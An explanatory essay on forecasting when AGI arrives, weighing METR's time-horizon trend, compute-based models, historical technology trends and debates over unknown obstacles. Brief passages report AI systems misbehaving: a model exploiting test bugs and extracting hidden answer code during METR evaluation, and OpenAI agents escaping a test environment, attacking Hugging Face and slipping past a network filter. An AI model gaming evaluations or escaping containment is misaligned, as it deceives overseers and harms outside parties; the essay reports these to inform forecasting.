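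Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor. If coding takes half the time of a project and AI makes it four times as fast, the project goes only 1.6 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. A modeller also has to avoid counting AI's help twice. Today's doubling time already includes any help researchers get from AI, so dividing it by today's speed-up would give too early a date. In August 2026 the group corrected an approximation in its code that could have caused a similar error.

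The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published that month, also gave the model two new ways of estimating how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The model had used only time horizons, and it now also uses revenue and coding uplift. Each forecaster in the group decides how much weight to give each method.

Most of the inputs are judgements informed by data. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put coding uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. Taken at face value, these figures mean that uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the newest model was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to researchers he respects. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and assumed 5 to 7 times a year.

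All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. They mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing, but they concede that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Forecasters also disagree partly for reasons outside the model. In April, Lifland's median for an automated coder was mid-2030, two years after Kokotajlo's. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland guessed that, apart from the explicit inputs, the biggest cause of such gaps was a "pure vibes-level difference" about how far coding agents still have to go.

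The group's dates moved only slightly earlier in August, but much earlier three months later. METR had investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4%.

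The new forecasts are for a *superhuman AI researcher*, a higher bar than the automated coder. It is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

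| Method in the November update | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

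The earliest date in the table comes from the fullest model, but there is reason to be cautious about it. If fewer than 4% of simulations match the evidence, fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs survive, and those runs are unusual in other ways. Lifland and colleagues explain that the surviving runs usually have AI with better research taste than the simpler method assumes. Discarding the other runs is the right way to update a sound model, but when a model assigned such a low probability to what happened, the model itself may be wrong. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later. The group described its search for what had gone wrong in the model as highly preliminary.

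The 1.7 is also uncertain. It comes from one company, and Anthropic redacted some of the key findings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which is directly relevant to whether obstacles will slow progress. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should shorten but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

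### An earlier model that ran too slow

Before METR's chart, the most influential timeline model was based on computing power. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated the model, usually called Bio Anchors, in 2020. She began by asking how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of the time. Since nobody knew, she took reference points from biology. A low one was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and a very high one was the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution. Others came from estimates of the computation needed to train an artificial network comparable to the brain.

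Cotra weighted these anchors to get a distribution for the threshold. She then projected how fast algorithms would improve, how fast computation would get cheaper and how much more developers would spend. In this model, AI arrives when somebody can afford the required computation, and her median arrival date was around 2050.

A retrospective published on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 attributed the late date mainly to the assumption about how fast algorithms improve. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose training needs a million times more effective compute than anyone now uses, which is about 20 doublings, and hardware and spending supply one doubling a year. If better algorithms supply another every two and a half years, the total is 1.4 doublings a year and the wait is about 14 years. If they supply one every eight months, the wait is 8 years.

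When Cotra wrote, only one study had tried to measure the speed of algorithmic progress, and its figure was much too low. She rounded down, but one defence of her in the retrospective's discussion was that rounding up would still have given far too late a date. A commenter was less sure that this one number explained the whole error. When Cotra later shortened her timeline, she listed about five changes, and none was a straightforward increase in the speed of algorithmic progress. Other inputs could therefore have produced an earlier date in 2020, and the commenter suspected that social pressure had kept her answer respectable, though that is hard to test. The verdict of "too late" is also provisional, because transformative AI has not arrived and the retrospective had to compare Cotra's date with newer forecasts.

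Most of the uncertainty in Bio Anchors came from the threshold, on which the anchors differed by many orders of magnitude. But the error the retrospective identifies was in the pace, which had seemed better understood.

### Where the measurements run out

A more immediate problem with METR's chart is that the best models had nearly exhausted even the enlarged set of tasks, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, but regards any figure above 16 hours as unreliable with those tasks. A threshold of one work-year is seven doublings beyond 16 hours, so the part of the curve that determines the date lies almost entirely outside the range METR has measured.

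Cheating also made the measurements harder. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In the full title of their November report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

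Even an accurate horizon applies only to tasks like those in the test. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check; its author had expected a factor of 4. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons are two or three times shorter. A 12-hour horizon on the test would therefore become 240 hours on the easily checked tasks and as little as 4 hours on the companies' own work. With the same 4-month doubling time and one-year threshold, the 240-hour horizon gives an arrival date of early 2027, and the 4-hour horizon gives early 2029.

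The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap. Using the companies' published figures, he estimates that the 80% horizon on real internal tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI.

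The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Redwood Research discusses the 50% horizon and Naam the 80% horizon. On real work, even a short task can fail because the request was unclear or a tool broke, so the success rate may fall less steeply as tasks get longer. If b in METR's formula were 0.4 instead of 0.8, a model with a 50% horizon of five hours would have an 80% horizon of nine minutes.

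Naam and Redwood Research disagree about how fast the gap between the test and real work is growing, which matters more for the date. If real work always lags the test by a factor of 33, the lag is five doublings, which at 4 months each delays arrival by 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If so, METR's doubling time is the wrong one for research, and the delay isn't fixed. Redwood Research did not think the gap was growing rapidly. A few months of data from one company are not enough to settle the disagreement.

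Research also requires judgement, which is hard to measure in hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm. Judgement may improve too, but nobody can yet calculate a doubling time from a score of zero useful designs and extrapolate it to a date.

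## Why might progress keep its pace although the obstacles are unknown?

A forecaster can expect obstacles and still extend METR's trend. AI researchers ran into problems throughout the years the trend covers, many of them unforeseen, and the measured doubling time includes the months they spent on them. If new problems are about as frequent and as hard in the coming years, the doubling time should stay roughly the same. Adding time for unknown obstacles would then count them twice.

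Suppose each doubling requires two months of routine work and overcoming one unforeseen obstacle. Obstacles take two months to overcome on average, though some take a week and others half a year. Nobody can say what the next one will be, but eight doublings will still take about 32 months, give or take six, because long and short delays partly cancel out.

This works because the obstacles are frequent and none is very large. Suppose instead that only one doubling in twenty meets an obstacle, which takes 40 months to overcome. The average delay is still two months per doubling, but there is a 66% chance that eight doublings in a row meet no obstacle. In that case, a forecaster would measure a doubling time of two months and see no sign of obstacles. METR's measurements since GPT-4 cover fewer than eight doublings, so they provide little evidence about obstacles this rare.

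The argument also assumes that researchers keep putting in enough effort to overcome each new problem. For computer chips, the effort needed grew a great deal over time.

### How S-curves add up to a steady trend

Gordon Moore, who later headed Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. The pace later slowed to a doubling every two years, but the growth continued for decades. A single technology usually follows an S-curve: it improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off near its limits. A series of S-curves can still produce roughly steady exponential growth if a new technology takes over when the old one flattens, which is how *The real cost of sequencing* explains Moore's law.

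Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, looked for the separate curves. They calculated the number of transistors per square millimetre in the densest chip that Intel or its forerunner Fairchild made each year from 1959 to 2013. Six S-curves fitted the data better than exponential growth, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. Burg and Ausubel tentatively link the waves to particular inventions, such as a new type of transistor in the 1960s and printing with deep-ultraviolet lasers in the 1990s.

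A tenfold rise every nine years is a doubling every 33 months, the same rate Burg and Ausubel found when they fitted a plain exponential to the data from 1973 on. An engineer who measured only the six steep years would have found a doubling every 22 months, while measuring only the three flat years might have suggested that progress was over. A trend is therefore a better guide if the record covers several waves.

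METR's faster doubling time dates only from 2024, so it may come mostly from one change of method. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a written debate with the researcher Abram Demski, who counts two such changes in recent years. In late 2022 OpenAI began training language models with human feedback to hold conversations, and in September 2024 it added training on reasoning problems whose answers a computer can check. Demski concedes that most apparent exponentials turn out to be sigmoids (S-curves), but replies that "so far, new sigmoids keep happening".

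Each doubling of chip density also became harder to achieve. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of roughly 6% or 7% a year. They find the same pattern in other industries, and conclude that exponential growth comes from large increases in research effort, which make up for falling research productivity. The obstacles in chips grew, and the trend held because companies hired more people to overcome them. Even so, Burg and Ausubel find that miniaturisation has slowed substantially over the past two decades.

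### The record of other technologies

Moore's law is famous partly because it lasted, so it is a biased example. A fairer test is to check how well someone in the past could have forecast many different technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They fitted a formula to the data up to a past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next.

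They tested six formulas, including Moore's law and Wright's law. In the general form of **Moore's law**, the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage every year. In **Wright's law**, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. A fixed-timeline model resembles Moore's law because its progress depends on the calendar rather than on total production, which stands in for effort in Wright's law.

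Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law did nearly as well because production of almost every technology grew exponentially. If cost falls as e^(−mt) and production to date grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to production to date raised to the power −m/g, which is Wright's law. As long as production grows steadily, the two laws give the same forecast.

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production slows. Suppose production to date doubles every year and cost falls 20% a year. If the doubling then slows to once every two years, Moore's law still implies a 20% fall each year, while Wright's law implies a 20% fall per doubling. Ten years later, cost would be 11% of what it was under Moore's law and 33% under Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from the two laws usually miss in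 the same direction and by similar amounts, as one would expect if production usually grows at a steady rate. The historical data are therefore good evidence that trends continue while effort grows steadily, but they provide little evidence about what happens when it doesn't.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts tend to be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock whose effect is permanent. An unforeseen obstacle is a shock in one direction, and a lucky invention is a shock in the other. For a forecast τ years ahead,

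error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of yearly changes the forecaster uses to estimate the drift. The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. Five years ahead, the typical error is about 3.0K if the forecaster uses six yearly changes and 4.2K if the forecaster uses two.

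Suppose AI's time horizon doubles three times a year on average, and a typical year is one doubling above or below that. A five-year forecast from six years of data would usually be wrong by about 3 doublings, or 12 months of average progress. With two years of data, the error would be about 17 months. But a longer record helps only if the pace stayed the same, and METR's measurements suggest that it didn't, so the smaller error isn't a clear reason to prefer METR's whole series to the data since 2024.

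Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on more than 6,000 forecasts, each made from only six years of cost data and reaching up to 20 years ahead. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, which made the squared errors about twice as large as the formula implied and the typical error about 40% larger. Once they allowed for these runs, the formula matched the errors well at almost every distance. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, which suggests that forecasts of AI need wide margins.

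Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts are the best evidence that trends continue despite unknown obstacles, but their selection of technologies favours that conclusion. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because the costs of those 13 had not clearly fallen. A technology that improved for a while and then stalled for many years could have failed that test. The forecasts were also about the cost of things people already knew how to make. A forecast of AGI predicts when a technology will do something it has never done, and an obstacle that hardly affects a cost curve could still prevent that.

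### Shulman's argument from inputs

Carl Shulman argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI is unusually likely to arrive soon, and his argument does not require a trend in capability. He starts with limits on how much computation AI might need. It probably needs more than a fruit fly's brain performs in a minute, and it shouldn't need more than a brute-force rerun of evolution. Someone who has no idea where the requirement lies between these limits can spread the probability evenly over the factors of ten. Each factor of ten that developers cover then has the same chance of being enough.

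Suppose 12 factors of ten in computation remain. If computation doubled every two years, developers would cover 0.15 of a factor each year, and AI would have about a 1.3% chance of arriving in the first year. If computation grows fourfold a year, they cover 0.6 of a factor each year, and the first-year chance is 5%. After ten years at that pace, six factors remain, and if AI still hasn't arrived, the chance for the next year is 10%.

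The 12 is invented, but the proportions follow Shulman's. He estimated that the computation used for AI had grown by more than 20 factors of ten since 1952, with nearly half of that growth coming since 2010. He expected the present expansion to cover around half of the remaining range in about ten years. To show that extra effort produces progress, he pointed out that climate campaigners had correctly predicted from the rise in investment that solar panels would become much cheaper.

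Shulman doesn't need to list the obstacles, because they are part of the reason the requirement is uncertain. But he does assume that enough computation, or something that grows with it, will overcome them all. Benson-Tilsen objected that original thinking is not growing nearly as fast as computation. He argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that many new researchers think alike or adapt existing ideas, and that if one insight depends on another, extra people can hardly speed up the sequence. If AGI needed five more insights in a row and each took six years, it would take 30 years, however fast computation grew.

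This is a strong reply to Shulman, because an even spread over amounts of computation doesn't account for an input that isn't computation. It is weaker against a measured trend. Original thinkers were presumably just as scarce while METR's horizon was doubling every few months, so the doubling time already includes any delay this scarcity caused. Their scarcity would break the trend only if AGI needed a kind of idea that progress on METR's tasks did not.

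Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, also on the Dwarkesh Podcast, suggested counting abilities as well as computation. The computation used in AI has grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude over ten years, and they asked how many core abilities AI gained in that time and how many it still lacks. If it gained five and lacks three, a steady rate implies about six more orders of magnitude. The calculation measures the rate at which AI overcame past obstacles per unit of computation instead of per month. However, it requires knowing how many abilities are missing, and an unknown obstacle may be an ability that nobody has thought to list.

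### When money, chips or power run short

If progress follows the logarithm of effort, multiplying effort by a given factor always produces the same number of doublings in the time horizon. If effort grows fourfold a year and the time horizon doubles every 4 months, each quadrupling of effort produces three doublings. If effort then grows only 1.5-fold a year, a quadrupling takes 41 months, and each doubling takes about 14.

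The next table extends METR's horizon from 12 hours in February 2026, doubling it every 4 months. In the last column, effort grows fourfold a year until January 2028 and 1.5-fold a year after that.

| Threshold | Effort keeps growing fourfold | Effort slows in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month | spring 2027 | spring 2027 |
| One work-year | mid-2028 | late 2029 |
| Three work-years | early 2029 | autumn 2031 |
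| Ten work-years | late summer 2029 | late summer 2033 |

A slowdown delays the higher thresholds most, because more of the doublings needed to reach them come after the slowdown. Disagreement about the threshold therefore becomes important, though it mattered little at a steady pace. Raising the threshold from one work-year to ten adds about 13 months in the middle column and almost four years in the last.

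Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a similar result from a model of AI research. In their model, developers use computation both to train AI systems and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If both uses grow half as fast, so does the logarithm of the time horizon. As a check, which they do not regard as decisive, they compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

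They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth in computation slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than under a simple extrapolation. These dates assume the slower trend of 2019 to 2025, so using METR's recent doubling times would make them earlier.

Money is the most obvious limit. A company that spends $20 billion on computing this year and triples that amount every year would need $180 billion in two years and $1.6 trillion in four. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 was the largest in history and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That is less than half of what the hypothetical company would need in its third year. OpenAI still depends on investors for much of its growth.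 Its operating loss in the second quarter of 2026 was $12.3 billion, on revenue of $6.7 billion, according to Liu Xiaojie's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Chips and electricity take time to supply even when funding is available. *The real cost of sequencing* cites Rock's law, under which the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. If computation grows fourfold a year and chips use 30% less energy per calculation each year, demand for electricity grows 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data centre, which uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, would have to grow to about 60 gigawatts in four years.

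These limits are known obstacles, so a forecaster can allow for them by assuming that effort will grow more slowly in later years. Demski does roughly this. He thinks investment in computing clusters cannot keep growing exponentially beyond 2030 unless something extreme happens, and that it may struggle to do so after 2028. He therefore expects that if AI that outdoes people at almost everything hasn't arrived by 2030, the chance of it arriving in any given year will plummet.

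In the example with 12 factors of ten, the yearly chance was 10% with six factors left and computation growing fourfold a year. If growth slows to 1.5-fold, developers cover only 0.18 of a factor each year, and the chance falls to 3%. Demski adds that if years of heavy investment had produced nothing dramatic by then, he would also have less confidence in the method. Both effects lower the yearly chance, but only the second depends on what researchers learn about the obstacles.

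Slower investment would matter less if AI could replace much of the missing effort. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to automation. By contrast, METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, though AI's contribution may simply differ between the two companies. Whitfill and colleagues exclude the possibility that AI could replace the missing effort, because they assume that only computation limits research on algorithms, so extra AI researchers achieve nothing without extra computation.

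### The training pauses of 2026

Developers can also slow progress on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August OpenAI shifted resources to safety and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer.

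In September, another agent got past a network filter and reached an outside chatbot, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that the company would not restart the affected run and did not rule out more pauses.

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October and announced this three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that this was 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt to releases.

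On 30 November, however, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next flagship model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. He attributed the delay to a need for stronger safeguards, not to any incident. UA.News reports that smaller research runs continue and will make up some of the lost time, but that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with security by January.

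A single pause of this length barely affects a forecast. Eleven days without progress would move every later date by 11 days, and six weeks would move them by about a third of a 4-month doubling time. Regular pauses would matter more because they change the pace. If a company lost six weeks in every half-year, its doubling time would rise from 4 months to 5.2, and the one-work-year threshold would move from mid-2028 to spring 2029. A permanent increase in the computation used for safety would have a smaller effect. Liu reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models. Even if all the company's work needed 20% more computation, fourfold annual growth would make up the difference in under two months.

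OpenAI's pauses are a harder problem for the argument from trends because progress itself caused them. The company stopped because its models had become good enough at hacking to escape. A trend measured up to 2025 can hardly include delays of this kind, and they may become longer or more frequent as models improve. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on a common ceiling on capability until they can monitor their models better, but no companies had agreed to this when he published the idea in November.

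## What is the argument that unknown obstacles make arrival dates misleading?

To predict when AGI will arrive, you need to know how capable AI is now, how fast it is improving and how much further it has to go. METR's chart gives rough measures of current capability and the rate of improvement. Critics of fixed timelines object that nobody knows how much further AI has to go, because nobody can list everything AGI requires that today's systems lack. The measured trend already includes the delays from past obstacles, but the remaining ones may be much harder, or of a kind that researchers have not met before.

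### Inventions that nobody could date

The bluntest version of this objection is the essay *Against AGI timelines*, whose author summed it up by saying that the history of technology "shows that you can't time things like this". One of its examples is spaceflight, where engineers speculating in advance got some things right but also produced many designs that nobody has ever built. Ideas for AGI are still speculative too. Today's training methods with far more computation may or may not produce a system that can improve itself all the way to AGI. A forecaster's failure to think of any obstacles is weak evidence that AGI is close.

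Spaceflight is a weak example, though. One reader objected that some of the unbuilt designs would have cost a superpower's entire GDP and earned nothing, and that people knew this at the time. Lack of money stopped them, which was a foreseeable obstacle, and AI companies have so far had little trouble raising money.

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* gives better examples of how hard arrival dates are to predict. It is a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. Two years before he flew, Wilbur Wright gloomily predicted that powered flight would take a thousand years (in other accounts, fifty). In 1903 the *New York Times* suggested one million to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew about two months later. Leo Szilard, the physicist who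 first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he had no way of knowing that the first one would be ready to test in six years.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an event can be easy to predict even when its timing is not. They think smarter-than-human AI will predictably be lethally dangerous, but they decline to say when it will arrive. A breakthrough might come tomorrow or take another ten years, and they want governments to act without waiting to find out.

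This is a good argument against naming a year, but a weaker one against giving probabilities. Nobody can say when a particular radioactive atom will decay, yet physicists can give its chance of decaying within any period. Szilard couldn't have predicted that the first atomic bomb would be built in 1945, but he might reasonably have said that one was likely within ten years if a government paid for it.

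An invention's arrival date also becomes easier to predict once people have made the discoveries it depends on. Szilard was far better placed to make such a prediction in 1939 than anybody would have been in 1839. In 1961 President Kennedy set the end of the decade as the deadline for landing a man on the Moon, and NASA met it because the remaining work was mostly very expensive engineering.

*Some examples of technology timelines* sets out several paths that AI might follow. It could resemble flying cars, which are possible in principle but never became practical, or contact lenses and weather forecasts, which kept improving in public until they were extremely good. Extrapolation would have worked quite well for weather forecasts but badly for flying cars. History therefore shows that people date inventions badly when a discovery is still missing, not that inventions can never be dated.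 The dispute is about whether AGI still needs such a discovery. Flying cars also give Yudkowsky and Soares a reason for caution, since knowing that something is possible doesn't always make it easy to predict that it will arrive.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Some people who think AGI does depend on a missing discovery compare it with Fermat's Last Theorem, where even the person who knew the problem best didn't realize how close he was to solving it. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but it had a gap. On the morning of 19 September 1994, after a year of trying to repair it, he was almost ready to give up. He took a final look to understand why his approach couldn't work, and suddenly saw how to complete the proof.

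In Russian roulette, you can calculate the risk because you know how many chambers and bullets the gun has. But to judge how far away an unmade discovery is, you would need the very knowledge that is missing. On this argument, researchers cannot tell whether AGI is one insight away or whether they lack most of what they need to know about intelligence, and giving a probability hides that uncertainty.

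The comparison is less damaging to probabilities than it looks, because a discovery can surprise everybody on the day it comes and still be reasonably likely over a longer period. Wiles was deciding whether to carry on, not making a forecast. Suppose an observer had given him a 1 in 500 chance of success each day. On the morning of the breakthrough she would still have said 0.2%, which sounds like a terrible forecast. But 1 in 500 a day implies a 52% chance of success within a year, which fits what happened rather well.

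A critic asked one defender of the comparison whether, at odds of 100 to 1 for either side, he would be indifferent between betting that a commercial nuclear fusion plant would exist by 2030 and betting that it wouldn't. Fusion also requires solving open problems, so somebody with no idea at all shouldn't care which side he takes. The defender admitted to a preference, but said it was only a feeling and he could learn nothing about the science from it. That is hard to accept, because feelings about fusion usually come from knowing something, such as how long power stations take to build.

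Wiles's experience is still a reason not to judge how near AGI is by how close researchers feel. It also suggests how a trend could mislead. If AGI needs one great insight, the chance of finding it might be about the same every year. Doubling METR's time horizon again would then bring AGI no closer, unless the more capable systems helped someone find the insight.

### Benson-Tilsen's missing ideas

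Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that AGI probably depends on several discoveries. By AGI he means more than a system that does many jobs well. It has to be able to work out how to work things out, which is how people came to have such large effects on the world. In his July 2025 debate with Abram Demski, he set out his argument roughly like this:

1. General intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms.
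2. Computer hardware doesn't contain those ideas by itself, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge. Before looking at the evidence, we should therefore expect AGI to be a long way off.
3. There is no strong evidence that we already have all or most of the ideas.
4. We should therefore take a fairly uninformed view of when AGI will come, leaning somewhat towards earlier dates.
5. An uninformed view spreads the probability over a long period.

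His examples of ideas on the right scale include search, universal computation and gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors. He thinks AI researchers are likely to miss ideas whose benefits are slow to appear, because they mostly get feedback from short tasks and small training runs. Evolution acts on whole organisms over whole lifetimes, so it can favour a small genetic change even if the benefit takes 20 years to appear.

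Demski accepts the first premise but expects the missing ideas to be much easier to find. He rejects the conclusion drawn from the second. Steel doesn't assemble itself into bridges, but you can't infer much from that about how soon you will have a bridge when thousands of engineers are trying to build one. This seems right, because the second premise shows only that somebody must do the work, not how much work is left.

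The third premise matters most. The obvious evidence against it is that people can now talk to a computer much as they would to another person. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, written in July 2023, Benson-Tilsen replies that most people concluded from this only that language models were more intelligent than they had expected, when they should also have concluded that conversation takes less intelligence than they had thought.

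Demski had seen something similar himself. A language model explained category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, without any mistake he could find, but it made basic errors when he asked a question unlike those in textbooks. A person who explained the subject that well would have coped much better. (He had not yet tried this with models trained to reason.)

By 2026 the evidence was more mixed. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded that July, Ord was impressed that AI had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because the disproof connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. But he added that AI had not yet shown it could invent new concepts or branches of mathematics.

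Benson-Tilsen listed things he thought language models probably wouldn't do within a few years, including inventing many interesting mathematical concepts, doing insightful science on their own, and matching existing models with 300 times less training data. He had expected AI to do very well at mathematics that doesn't require new concepts, so he can accept the disproof and keep his third premise. Even so, connecting distant fields looks closer to original work than anything in Demski's conversations about category theory. Demski complains that critics who define creativity as whatever AI hasn't done yet risk mistaking the next item on the list for a fundamental barrier.

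### "No blockers" and "we just need X"

Benson-Tilsen often meets people who believe that AGI could arrive at any time because the earlier obstacles are gone. *AGI in sight*, for example, says that its authors saw many obstacles to AGI five years earlier but, after advances such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, no longer had "any obstacle left in mind" that they didn't expect to overcome.

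Benson-Tilsen replies that a bridge stays up because somebody designed it to carry the load, not merely because nothing prevents it from standing. Kokotajlo offered a counterexample: farmers have bred better animals for centuries with almost no idea of how the animals' bodies work. Benson-Tilsen accepts this, but says that breeders start with animals that evolution has already made extremely good at growing and surviving, while AI researchers have no such stock of working minds to select from. If they were modifying detailed computer copies of human brains, he would expect AGI substantially sooner.

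Another version of the argument is that, with so many people competing to build AGI, someone will find whatever is missing. Benson-Tilsen partly agrees, but points out that this can't show that nothing is missing. If something is missing, finding it will still take time.

A similar argument is that "we just need X", where X might be memory, continual learning or self-play. Researchers may have a useful form of X without having the form that AGI needs, and can then conclude too early that X is solved. In self-play, for example, an AI improves by competing against copies of itself. Self-play made the program AlphaZero superhuman at chess and Go, and it supplies unlimited training data, so people infer that it could take AI to AGI. But Benson-Tilsen notes that when children play, they do far more than repeat a fixed game against themselves.

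These are good objections to a date derived from a list of named obstacles, but they are much weaker against a forecast based on METR's trend, which doesn't depend on such a list.

### The debate with Demski

Demski began the 2025 debate with a simple extrapolation. GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024. Demski argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around human level. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen answered that it wouldn't be a coincidence, because the models learned from human writing.

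Demski accepted this, but replied that both changes of method he counts had raised the limit. A model that only imitates human text can't do much better than the text. With human feedback, the limit becomes what people can recognise as good, even if they couldn't have written it. Training on checkable problems raises the limit again, well beyond human performance in some subjects.

At an earlier live discussion, Benson-Tilsen repeatedly named flaws in language models, and Demski suggested a way to fix each one. A participant named Mateusz compared this to whack-a-mole, because however many flaws they discussed, there would probably be another that neither had thought of. He concluded that confidently forecasting that superintelligence will arrive soon requires a general understanding of intelligence, because a list of fixes can't cover flaws that nobody has found.

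Demski replied that one missed flaw could be fatal in AI safety, but researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again as often as they like. Demski also argued that these researchers don't need to fix every flaw themselves, because if AI becomes good enough at programming and related work, it can speed up AI research and help with the remaining flaws.

The first reply shows that researchers may eventually succeed, but it gives little indication of when. If each remaining flaw takes four months to fix, ten flaws will take just over three years and fifty will take almost 17. A forecaster can't tell which number is right from knowing that researchers have unlimited retries, so Demski's case for an early date depends on his second reply.

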